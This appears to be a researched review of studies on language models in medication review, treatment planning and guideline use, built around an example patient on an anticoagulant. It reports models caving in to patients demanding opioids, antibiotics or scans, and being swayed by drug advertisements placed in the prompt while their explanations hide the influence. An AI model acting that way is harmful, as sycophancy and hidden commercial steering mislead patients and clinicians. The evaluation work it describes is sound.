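Liévin and colleagues describe the scores of three newer general-purpose models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5, as "largely comparable" to AMIE's. These models had an easier task, because they received the relevant drug information directly, while AMIE had to search for it.

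### Reviewing whole medication lists

In a medication review, unlike an exam question that names the drug to consider, the reviewer starts with everything the patient takes and has to work out what is wrong, if anything. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on this task using the records of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. OpenAI released the model for anyone to download in August 2025. It had one attempt per patient and no drug reference. The records contained coded diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but no written notes. A clinician assessed each problem the model raised, added any it had missed, and judged its proposed fix.

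The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem. It also raised a false alarm for 12 of the 71 patients with nothing wrong (17%). But it correctly identified every problem in only 121 of the 206, and its fix was fully correct for 71 of those 121. So only about a third of the patients who needed a change received a fully correct review. The paper's headline figure of 46.9% is higher because it includes 59 patients whom the model rightly left alone.

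The eight safety rules test more directly whether the model can spot contraindications. In 52 patients, the clinician confirmed that a broken rule was a real problem. The model flagged all 52 for something, but identified the confirmed problem in only 43.

The perfect detection rate is less certain than it looks, because the clinician could see the model's answers while reviewing the records. When the researchers reran the model ten times per patient, the patients it had originally passed stayed unflagged only 63% of the time. Another run would have raised more flags, and the clinician might have accepted some of them as real problems.

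The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 were factual errors. The model claimed, for instance, that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel. In another patient's review it called the same brand an opioid. The other 153 failures came from handling the patient's situation badly:

- In 51 cases the model was overconfident, often acting without getting information it needed. It advised withholding one patient's methotrexate without consulting the specialist who managed it, which could have caused a relapse.
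- In 49 it applied standard guidance without adjusting for the patient. It wanted to restart four heart medicines in a frail 80-year-old woman who had come off them nine months earlier.
- In 30 it misunderstood how British healthcare works. One woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril to make up 3.75 mg, a dose that no single tablet provides, and the model told her to stop the smaller one.
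- In 23 it chose a sensible goal but an unsafe way to reach it, such as stopping amitriptyline at once when the patient needed to reduce it gradually.

One case in the last group resembles our patient's. The model recommended the reduced 2.5 mg dose of apixaban for someone with atrial fibrillation without first calculating the person's bleeding risk.

The prompt may have contributed to some of these failures. It called for specific instructions, and its example of a good answer began "Stop verapamil immediately." The only failure that the clinician rated as potentially severe was that same advice, given for a woman who probably took verapamil to control her heart rate. Other mistakes occurred even though the prompt included a note that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose.

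The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would cause no harm or mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, and that 7.5% would cause moderate harm. Reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances for serious harm than emergency prescribing. The model also did worse with more complicated patients, with its average score falling from 0.83 out of 1 for those on four drugs or fewer to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

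### A model assisting pharmacists

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested whether a model helps pharmacists find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 fictional cases containing 91 errors, based on reports from a Singapore hospital. A typical case had 13 medication orders. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. To get credit, a reviewer had to identify the drug and the problem and propose an acceptable fix.

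The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model, but the study was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model caught 52% by itself and the pharmacists caught 66% with its help. Only 35% of the problems the model reported by itself matched the expert panel's list, compared with 57% of those the pharmacists reported when working with it, so the pharmacists seem to have filtered out many of its false alarms.

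They did not filter out all of it, and their accuracy on wrong doses fell from 52% alone to 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues compare this to a study in which inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. Automation bias would explain both results. Giving Claude the hospital's own drug guidance did not help, although it improved the four weaker models in the study.

### Agents that look drugs up

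A retrieval system usually searches once, before the model answers. An agent is a model that can call other software as it works, so it can read one result and then decide what to look up next. *TxAgent* (2025) describes an agent that chooses treatments by alternating between reasoning and calling software tools. It has more than 200 tools, which query American drug labels and other biomedical databases. For our patient, it might retrieve the interactions section of the ibuprofen label, find the warning about anticoagulants, and then check how apixaban's dose depends on kidney function.

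TxAgent was the baseline for *CURE-Bench*, a 2025 competition in drug decision-making and treatment planning. Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group that ran it, says the competition drew 398 teams (*NeurIPS CUREBench*, 2025). *CureAgent* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) reports that TxAgent scored 69.3% on the final test set, although it runs on a small model. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released after the competition, scored 71.0% from memory and 81.3% with web search. The model from the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b, scored 39.9%, so stronger models might have done better on the NHS records too.

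Xie and Zhang also examined 73 questions that TxAgent got wrong. About two thirds of the errors came from faulty reasoning or retrieval, and in most of these TxAgent had found enough evidence but did not use it. In their own entry, several copies of TxAgent therefore only collect evidence. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash each read a different batch and answer the question, and the majority answer is used. The entry scored 83.8% and took second place in the competition's tool-use track. Adding tools does not always improve accuracy, which fell from 92.0% to 87.5% on a practice set when Xie and Zhang expanded TxAgent's library from about 200 tools to more than 600.

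ATHENA-R1, a newer agent from the Harvard group, learns through trial and error which information to look up. *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 456 cases in which several drugs treat the disease, but pregnancy, other illnesses or other medicines make some of them unsuitable for the patient. ATHENA-R1 chose correctly in 82.9% of cases and GPT-5 in 72.2%. GPT-5 did worse when given the same tools, which it used in only 1% of cases, and forcing it to use them did not help.

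The size of ATHENA-R1's lead depends on how the answers are scored. The models answered in free text, and GPT-5 matched each answer to one of the listed options. When ATHENA-R1 matched its own answers to the options instead, it scored 74.8%, only 2.6 points ahead of GPT-5. The researchers also generated the cases from American drug labels, which ATHENA-R1 can look up.

Physicians also rated ATHENA-R1's answers to three real hospital cases. One patient had severe asthma and had recently had a heart attack. ATHENA-R1 correctly ruled out propranolol because it can narrow the airways, but the beta-blockers it recommended instead included carvedilol. Carvedilol blocks the same receptors in the airways, and its US label lists asthma as a contraindication. Two of the three physicians gave the answer average ratings of 4.75 and 4.38 out of 5, and the third gave it 2.17.

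## What do models do when guidelines conflict, change or do not fit the patient?

A single drug label was enough to show that ATHENA-R1 was wrong to recommend carvedilol. Clinical guidelines are harder to apply. The advice for one of a patient's diseases may conflict with the advice for another. The guideline a model learned may be out of date or come from another country. A plan can also follow the right guideline and still be wrong for the patient.

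### Five diseases, five sets of advice

Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005), in *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, applied every relevant guideline to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic lung disease. They chose the simplest and cheapest option wherever a guideline allowed a choice, but her plan still included 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, plus 14 other tasks such as exercises and dietary rules.

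Some of the advice also clashed. The naproxen for her arthritis could raise her blood pressure and, combined with the aspirin recommended for her diabetes, cause bleeding. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline cautioned against it for some people with advanced nerve damage. Seven of the nine guidelines the researchers examined covered the target disease together with one other condition, but only four addressed older people with several conditions. None discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan.

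Several guidelines now deal with multimorbidity, according to *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline-driven phenomenon?*, a report from a working group of guideline developers. But guidelines cannot cover all of the thousands of possible disease combinations.

The 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation has a smaller version of the same problem. A guideline for her heart condition would recommend an anticoagulant, and one for arthritis might recommend an anti-inflammatory tablet such as ibuprofen, with a drug such as omeprazole to protect the stomach. A model that planned for her heart and her joints separately could recommend all three drugs and cite a guideline for each. Some guidelines warn about this combination. The arthritis guidance that Boyd and colleagues reviewed included advice for patients on anticoagulants and for those with kidney disease, but a model has to find both passages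 and apply them together.

### A simulated specialist meeting

Hospitals often handle such patients by bringing several specialists together. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested whether language models could imitate this. They used four cases with answer keys written by clinicians, and four models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model planned treatment under three set-ups:

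- **Direct:** the model wrote a plan straight from the case.
- **Step by step:** the model listed the goals of treatment and any conflicts among the drugs before writing the plan.
- **Team:** one copy of the model played a general practitioner, who could call in copies playing specialists. They debated each conflict for up to five rounds.

Models did better when they worked step by step. In one case, a 70-year-old man with kidney disease, high blood pressure and new atrial fibrillation was taking five medicines. The plans written without working step by step put him on seven or eight and introduced one or two drug interactions. The step-by-step plans had five or six medicines, and two of the four introduced no interactions.

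The team added little beyond that. Its clearest success was with a man who needed urgent surgery two months after receiving a heart stent. He had to stop one anti-clotting drug before the operation and take a short-acting substitute in the meantime. Mistral, the smallest model, scored three out of six on this case alone and five and a half as a team. The other models' teams did less well, and discussion sometimes introduced inaccurate details. The researchers concluded that one model working in steps performed as well as a team, although four cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

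Most of the errors were omissions. A 76-year-old woman was taking aspirin after a mini-stroke, and it had given her an ulcer. The drug protecting her stomach was making her osteoporosis worse. None of the models recommended anything wrong for her, but the plans covered only two to five of the seven actions in the answer key. The scoring partly explains this, because the key spread those actions over several alternative plans, so a model that chose one good plan could not get full marks. Other omissions matter more to patients. For a woman taking warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens it, the direct plans kept both drugs and did not specify a dose change.

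Most models were more likely to add or remove a drug than to substitute another, which led to unnecessary drugs. The preferred option for the woman with the ulcer was to replace aspirin with clopidogrel, which is easier on the stomach, but only one of the four models, Qwen2.5, proposed it. An early version of the team made the problem worse because each specialist wrote a separate plan and the system merged them, which produced redundant medicines. Boyd and colleagues had combined five sets of guidelines on paper in much the same way.

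### Old editions and other countries

The answer key for the woman with the ulcer was out of date. It listed stopping the stomach-protecting drug as correct, but current guidelines recommend continuing it, so the researchers accepted either answer.

Models have this problem on a much larger scale, because their training text mixes old and new editions. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested whether models can tell the two apart. They used language models to assemble 3,411 series of guidelines from more than 20,000 articles, with each series covering one organization and one topic, and to pick out recommendations that had changed. The resulting 721 multiple-choice questions each offer the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

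GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. The older GPT-4.1 did about as well, at 71.1% and 16.9%. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the date a model's training text ends. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because new guidelines appear less often in the training text than established ones. A model may therefore reproduce an old guideline even if it trained on the new one.

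The models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate when a question asked about an earlier edition of a guideline as when it asked about the current one. The researchers also asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline at the time. GPT-5 changed its answer in the right year for only 3.6% of the guidelines.

A patient's record may contain a lot of outdated advice. Our patient might have an old note recommending aspirin for her atrial fibrillation. Doctors once commonly gave aspirin to people with the condition whom they considered unsuitable for warfarin, but current guidelines advise against relying on it for this purpose. A model that can't tell the note is outdated may treat it as a good reason to withhold the anticoagulant.

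The test is a limited guide to practice because its questions name the guideline and the year, so they measure memory of particular documents more than what a model would recommend unprompted. The test also counts the latest edition in its collection as "current", and some of those editions date from as early as 2008.

Guidelines can differ between countries even when they rest on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. The American guideline bases treatment on bone density combined with a fracture-risk calculator that uses about ten facts about the patient. The guideline for German-speaking countries uses bone density, sex, age and about 50 other facts. The same woman could qualify for a drug under one guideline but not the other.

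Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested Google's Gemini models on guidelines that conflict or change. The patient scenarios were based on BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. In 731 scenarios, the American and international editions differ, and another 630 rest on American guidance that changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Web search raised the models' adherence to the new guidance by 4.6 percentage points and to the international guidance by 4.2 points. The models still did much worse than when the researchers gave them the relevant guidance directly, so finding the right guidance remains a large part of the problem. Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers, although the researchers calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings.

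### When the plan fits the guideline but not the patient

Scoring treatment plans by how closely they agree with guidelines is convenient, and Google's researchers have used this method for AMIE. But a study from intensive care shows that it can miss a lot.

Patients who are struggling to breathe can often avoid a tube in the windpipe by receiving either high-flow oxygen through the nose or air under pressure through a tight mask. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommend one or the other for 1,261 intensive-care stays in San Diego. Claude received recent measurements, clinical notes, a summary of the guidelines and the output of a separate statistical model. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 of the cases. Claude's recommendation fitted the guidelines in 19 of them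 (95%), but the physicians agreed with it overall in only 13 (65%).

In some cases, Claude missed a reason to avoid the mask, such as vomiting blood, confusion or right heart failure. Its explanations left out important clinical information in six cases and contained a clinically significant mistake in three. The physicians judged that the errors in two cases could cause severe harm or death. In several other cases, either treatment was acceptable, and the physicians did not always agree with one another. The three physicians individually agreed with Claude in 17, 14 and 15 cases.

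Lu and colleagues chose cases to challenge Claude, including some where it disagreed with the statistical model, so the 65% figure does not estimate how it would do on ordinary patients. They deliberately gave contraindications little emphasis in the prompt because many must be checked at the bedside, and they planned for the finished tool to take doctors through a list. Still, a plan that ignores a contraindication can get full marks for concordance if the guideline summary does not mention it.

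Across all 1,261 stays, patients tended to do better when their treatment matched Claude's recommendation. When Claude recommended high-flow oxygen, 24% of the 188 patients who received it later needed a breathing tube, compared with 53% of the 17 who received the mask instead. But 17 patients is a small group, and doctors may have chosen the mask because those patients were already sicker.

Given real hospital records, models may fail to reach the guideline's answer. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 80 patients in Berlin with a severely narrowed heart valve. A team of specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 patients and a new valve delivered through a catheter for 56. A model that always answered "catheter" would match the team 70% of the time, so the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which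 is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

When the models received the original medical reports, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had a kappa of 0.22. Adding a summary of the guideline raised its kappa to 0.40 but made little difference to the other models. When doctors condensed each patient's reports into a short case summary and the prompt also included the guideline, the best kappa rose to 0.63.

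The main obstacle was therefore getting the facts about the patient out of the reports. Even with the guideline in its prompt, Google's PaLM 2 recommended the catheter for a 56-year-old man at low surgical risk. It cited severe frailty and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had. Once doctors had extracted the facts, a simple program following the guideline's flowchart did about as well as the best language models. The reports were in German, and all the models date from early 2025 or before, so today's models may do better.

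Models can score very well when their inputs are tidier. In *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek outperformed oncologists in a blinded evaluation on real cases. But the models received only clinical and pathology information, not details of insurance, drug availability or the patient's wishes, and the researchers caution that the scores reflect agreement with guidelines more than the feasibility of the plans. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* points out that neither guidelines nor the decisions of specialist panels are an absolute standard for judging models, because both involve interpretation.

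When American health programs were beginning to pay doctors partly for meeting standards based on single-disease guidelines, Boyd and colleagues warned that this could reward doctors for ignoring the complexity of patients with several diseases. A benchmark that scores models on agreement with such guidelines could encourage developers to ignore that complexity too.

An average concordance score also doesn't show the direction of a model's errors. *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) put 26 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots over three days in late 2025. The questions came from a guideline on when a dentist can preserve the living pulp inside a damaged tooth instead of performing a root canal. All four chatbots averaged between 91% and 97%.

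GPT-5 erred toward yes, giving that answer to about 15% of the questions where the right answer was no. Gemini 2.5 Flash made that mistake less than 2% of the time. But when the prompt described it as an experienced endodontist, a root canal specialist, it wrongly answered no to 10% of the questions where the right answer was yes, up from 4% without that description. A wrong yes could lead a dentist to try to save a pulp that is already dead, while a wrong no could lead to an unnecessary root canal. For our patient, the equivalent would be one model approving the ibuprofen and another withholding the anticoagulant.

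These differences are based on few questions. Judging by the percentages, the right answer was "no" for only 14, so GPT-5 got about two of those wrong each time. The change in Gemini's answers was not statistically significant.

### What retrieval leaves undecided

Retrieval, which should be good at correcting outdated knowledge, has had uneven results so far. In a separate comparison by Guan and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current recommendations without tools, 85.3% with one set of search tools and 76.6% with another. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but answered incorrectly after a web search also returned other documents. The researchers blame conflicts between the retrieved sources. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models did better with condensed excerpts than with the full text of the guidance, which suggests that surplus material can also worsen performance.

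When guidelines from different editions or countries disagree, a developer can at least write a rule for which source takes priority. The newest edition of a guideline normally replaces older ones. Under the rubric of the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026), models should use Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, then those from other regions, and should explain the limitations of any lower-priority source they rely on.

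Such a rule is much harder to write for different diseases. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, analyzed 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug that also protects the kidneys. They translated each recommendation into a logical rule with conditions and an action, then used a program to find pairs of rules that give the same patient opposite advice. The two rules applied to exactly the same group of patients in only 37 pairs, and to different but overlapping groups in 2,442. For example, one rule may favor the drug for people with kidney disease, while another warns against it for people with low blood pressure. Both rules can be sound, but they conflict for a patient who has both conditions.

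A single warning about low blood pressure can conflict with many recommendations to use the drug, so the count does not measure how many patients are affected. But these conflicts show why retrieving accurate, up-to-date guidelines may not be enough. A search could return both the warning and a recommendation, and the model would still have to decide which takes priority.

Models may not notice when guidelines conflict. Xie and Du gave GPT-5 and other 2025 models pairs of rules mixed with up to eight unrelated ones, and the models detected only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. Their own system, which combines a language model with a logic program, did far better. However, they built the test from that system's output, with corrections by clinical experts, which probably favors it. The system also mistranslated about a fifth of the rules. It can flag a conflict but does not determine whether protecting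 the kidneys matters more than avoiding dangerously low blood pressure.

For our patient, the first decision is fairly easy. The model should not follow the advice to take anti-inflammatory tablets, because there are safer ways to treat her pain. But if those fail and the pain keeps her at home, she may have to choose between better pain relief and a lower risk of bleeding, and the model could not learn which she would prefer from more guidelines.

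## Do recommendations follow the patient's wishes or irrelevant cues?

Suppose the 78-year-old woman tells the model that she would rather put up with pain than risk a bleed. Its advice about painkillers should take that into account. But the advice should not change if an advertisement for a brand of anticoagulant appears above her question. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it recommends the standard treatment to everyone, the advertisement won't affect its advice, but her preference won't either. A model that adjusts its advice to fit whatever people tell it will take her preference into account, but it will also recommend antibiotics for a cold when a patient asks for them.

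### Shared decision-making

In shared decision-making, the doctor explains the evidence about each option, the patient explains what matters to her, and they choose together. It is most useful when a choice is preference-sensitive, meaning that several options are medically reasonable and the best one depends on how the patient weighs their benefits, harms and inconvenience. Whether the woman should take an anticoagulant is preference-sensitive because it depends on how much she dreads a bleed. If she takes apixaban, the dose depends on her age, weight and creatinine rather than her preferences.

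When nobody asks what a patient wants, the patient gets the default treatment. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) describes this problem in children with complex medical needs, for whom there is little trial evidence. Their treatment tends toward intensive, high-risk options even when gentler ones are equally reasonable. Language models also have default recommendations, and researchers have begun to measure them.

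### When the patient's wishes change

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether four models from 2025 change their advice when a patient states a preference. The cases came from 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. Software picked out 69 notes in which preferences seemed to matter and turned them into 22 short case descriptions. The main experiment used two of these, one about a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care doctor and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

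Each model answered each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 patient preferences. These were pairs of opposing statements on six matters: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural versus conventional remedies. For example, one patient said "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller", while another was willing to take more risk for a better outcome. With four models and two cases, this made 104 trials.

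The models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5. Basu used four measures:

- **Default value orientation:** the model's average ratings for aggressiveness and risk when the patient states no preference.
- **Value sensitivity index:** the change in the aggressiveness rating when the patient states a preference, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows.
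- **Directional concordance rate:** how often the rating moved in the expected direction. This covers only eight of the 12 statements, because wanting a simple plan, for instance, does not imply wanting a more or less aggressive one.
- **Value acknowledgment rate:** how often the model reported that it had taken the patient's values into account.

The acknowledgment rate was 100% for every model. The other results varied:

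| Model | Default aggressiveness | Sensitivity index | Average change in points | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

Basu describes these changes of 0.5 to 1.1 points as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but they are 13% to 27% on the paper's own index. Dividing the changes by four twice gives the lower figures. The models therefore responded more than the paper's discussion suggests, though still modestly.

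The prompt helps explain the perfect acknowledgment rate, because it told the models to integrate any stated preferences and required them to report whether they had. Since the models acknowledged preferences every time, a line such as "given your wish to avoid side effects" is poor evidence that the wish affected the plan.

It is also unclear how far the ratings should have moved. A man with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies may still need an urgent heart tracing, so the right change may sometimes be zero. No clinician judged the recommendations, and a model could change its rating without changing its advice, or change its advice without changing its rating. Each default rating is the average of only two answers. GPT-5.2's 3.5, for example, averages a 4 for the heart case and a 3 for the cancer case. Models that started at 2.0 could drop by at most one point when a patient wanted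 gentler treatment.

A gap of 1.5 points between models would still matter a great deal if a larger study confirmed it, particularly for patients who never mention their preferences. Researchers at the RAISE Symposium have proposed labels, like nutrition labels on food, that would disclose such leanings. Basu's results suggest that one number per model would not be enough, because GPT-5.2's default differed between the two cases.

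Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the heart case. Two raised directional concordance from four of eight statements to five, but neither improvement was statistically significant. One had the model score each treatment option against several criteria, including the patient's values, and the other had it report its own default leanings before answering. Having the model list the patient's values first slightly reduced its sensitivity. A second round in which the model audited its own recommendation could not have had any effect, because the audit's suggestions were never fed back into the recommendation.

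### Fifty dilemmas and 25 doctors

A larger study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), used 50 dilemmas between two medically defensible options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold someone in a psychiatric emergency against their will. Language models drafted the cases, and two physicians had to approve each one. The physicians rejected more than half of the drafts. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once.

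In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options.

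A model's consistency can become a problem when a hospital or an app uses only that model, because thousands of patients then get recommendations with the same leaning. An individual doctor might be just as consistent if asked ten times, but a patient can get a second opinion from a doctor with different leanings.

Chandak and colleagues estimated these leanings from the choices themselves. For each option, they recorded whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) each of four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. They then found the weights that best predict a model's choices, using this formula:

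log-odds of choosing option 1 = sum over the four values of weight × (score of option 1 − score of option 2)

After the weights were rescaled to add up to 100%, respect for the patient's wishes made up 43.7% of the total for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The exact percentages are uncertain, because when other physicians rescored the options, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians.

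The study also tested more directly whether models respond to patients' wishes. The researchers rewrote the sentences in each case that express values and gave the new versions to three models. When they changed only the wording, fewer than 9% of decisions flipped, compared with 3% when they reran the original. When they reversed the values, 23% flipped. The models were clearly responding to the meaning and not just the words, but more than three quarters of their decisions stayed the same. Some of those decisions were probably right to stay the same, since a patient's wishes do not always settle a case in which other people are at risk, and nobody has established how many should have flipped.

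A model might discuss our patient's fear of bleeding at length, yet recommend the anticoagulant regardless of what she says.

### When an advertisement comes first

An advertisement contains no information about the patient, so it should not affect the choice of drug. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of this by Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. The researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement, and kept everything else the same. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the advertisement and 35% without it.

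In the main experiment, the models chose among four drugs, and the advertisement described its product without telling the model to recommend it. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss physician's summary of the paper, reports large differences between developers. With advertisements, all three Gemini models chose the promoted drug more than 20 percentage points more often, and OpenAI's models chose it 3 to 18 points more often. The advertisements had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In four combinations of model and drug, two of them involving dapagliflozin for heart failure, the model went from never choosing the promoted drug to always choosing it.

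Most of the shifts were between acceptable treatments. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or clearly inferior drugs. The researchers did not study whether the changes affected prescriptions, costs or patients' health. They tested only general-purpose models, in the versions available in February 2026.

They also put the advertisement in the prompt. An advertisement shown beside a finished answer cannot have influenced it, so the result applies only where promotional text reaches the model. Whether it does will depend on how companies build their products. OpenAI announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026. In October, Google confirmed that advertisements in its AI search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews, can now include certain pharmaceutical products (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical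 Drugs*).

Promotional text can also reach a model through an ordinary web search, without a paid advertisement. Researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, conditions for which some clinics sell stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

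### Why a single answer hides the influence

At the study's average rates, if 1,000 patients could each acceptably take any of several drugs, a model would recommend the advertised drug to 350 of them without the advertisement and to 476 with it. A doctor who reviewed all 476 recommendations might find nothing wrong with any of them, and could not tell which ones the advertisement had caused.

The models' explanations often don't reveal the advertisement's influence. In a subset of written answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jeannot reports that answers recommending the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in the other answers, so a sales claim can look like a clinical reason. The models' stated confidence did not change, so it doesn't reveal the influence either.

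In paired testing, a tester runs two versions of a case that differ in only one detail, for example by deleting an advertisement from one of them, and compares the model's answers. The answers should match if the detail is irrelevant, but if it is a wish that ought to change the plan, they should differ in the right direction. Doctors can't make this kind of comparison between treatments, because they can't see how the same patient would have done on another one.

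One pair is rarely enough, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The tester has to run both versions repeatedly, over many cases, and measure how often the answer changes when the question stays the same. In Chandak and colleagues' study, that background rate was 3%, so a detail that changed 3% of decisions would not have shown any influence.

Paired testing, such as comparing recommendations with and without an advertisement, can also miss a bias that is present in both versions. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a release from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), summarizes a *Nature Health* study by Ueda, Sato and colleagues of about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but the models' first choice was the same product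 in 97.5% of cases on average. The models also tended to prefer brand-name drugs to generics, which could raise costs. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, likewise warns that a model's default can amount to promoting one manufacturer. To detect this kind of preference, a tester would have to compare the recommendations with a list of equivalent products.

A user can make a rough version of the comparison by asking the model for the alternatives and the reason it prefers one of them, as Jeannot advises doctors to do. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations outside medicine, found that adding a short instruction to the user's question removed the sponsor's influence in all 12 models tested.

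### Labels that may or may not matter

An earlier study by Omar and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to look for bias against groups of patients in 1.7 million model outputs. According to Basu's summary, the models gave systematically different recommendations for cases with certain labels for race, housing or sexual orientation.

Such results are harder to interpret than the effect of an advertisement, because whether a label is relevant depends on the decision. A patient's sexual orientation has no bearing on how to treat a broken wrist. Homelessness may not change which antibiotic would cure an infection, but it could be a good reason to avoid a drug that needs refrigeration or to arrange follow-up differently. If a model gives a homeless patient a different plan, the tester has to judge whether the difference helps him follow the treatment or just gives him worse care. Clinicians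 therefore need to decide before the test which labels should matter in each case.

A model can also infer a patient's wishes from labels, for example that an old woman wants gentle treatment or that a poor man wants the cheapest drug. These inferences are sometimes wrong, so it is safer to ask the patient.

### Requests for the wrong drug

A patient's request can combine a wish that deserves respect with a false belief. For example, someone with a viral sinus infection who demands antibiotics wants relief, but antibiotics do not work against viruses. A model that goes along with the request shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken.

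*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models available in October 2025. Each played an emergency doctor facing a patient who wanted something that guidelines advise against: opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for probable viral sinusitis, or a CT scan for a migraine-like headache with no warning signs. Another model played the patient and kept up the pressure for ten exchanges, whatever the doctor said. The doctor's prompt included the relevant guideline.

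The models gave in to 27.2% of the patients who wanted opioids, 37.9% of those who wanted antibiotics and 44.0% of those who wanted a scan. The averages conceal enormous differences between models, as these five show:

| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
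| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure covers 25 conversations. Three other models judged whether the doctor had given in, and two physicians who checked 95 conversations almost always agreed with them. Newer models were not reliably firmer. GPT-5 mini gave in to 46.7% of patients overall, compared with 9.3% for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

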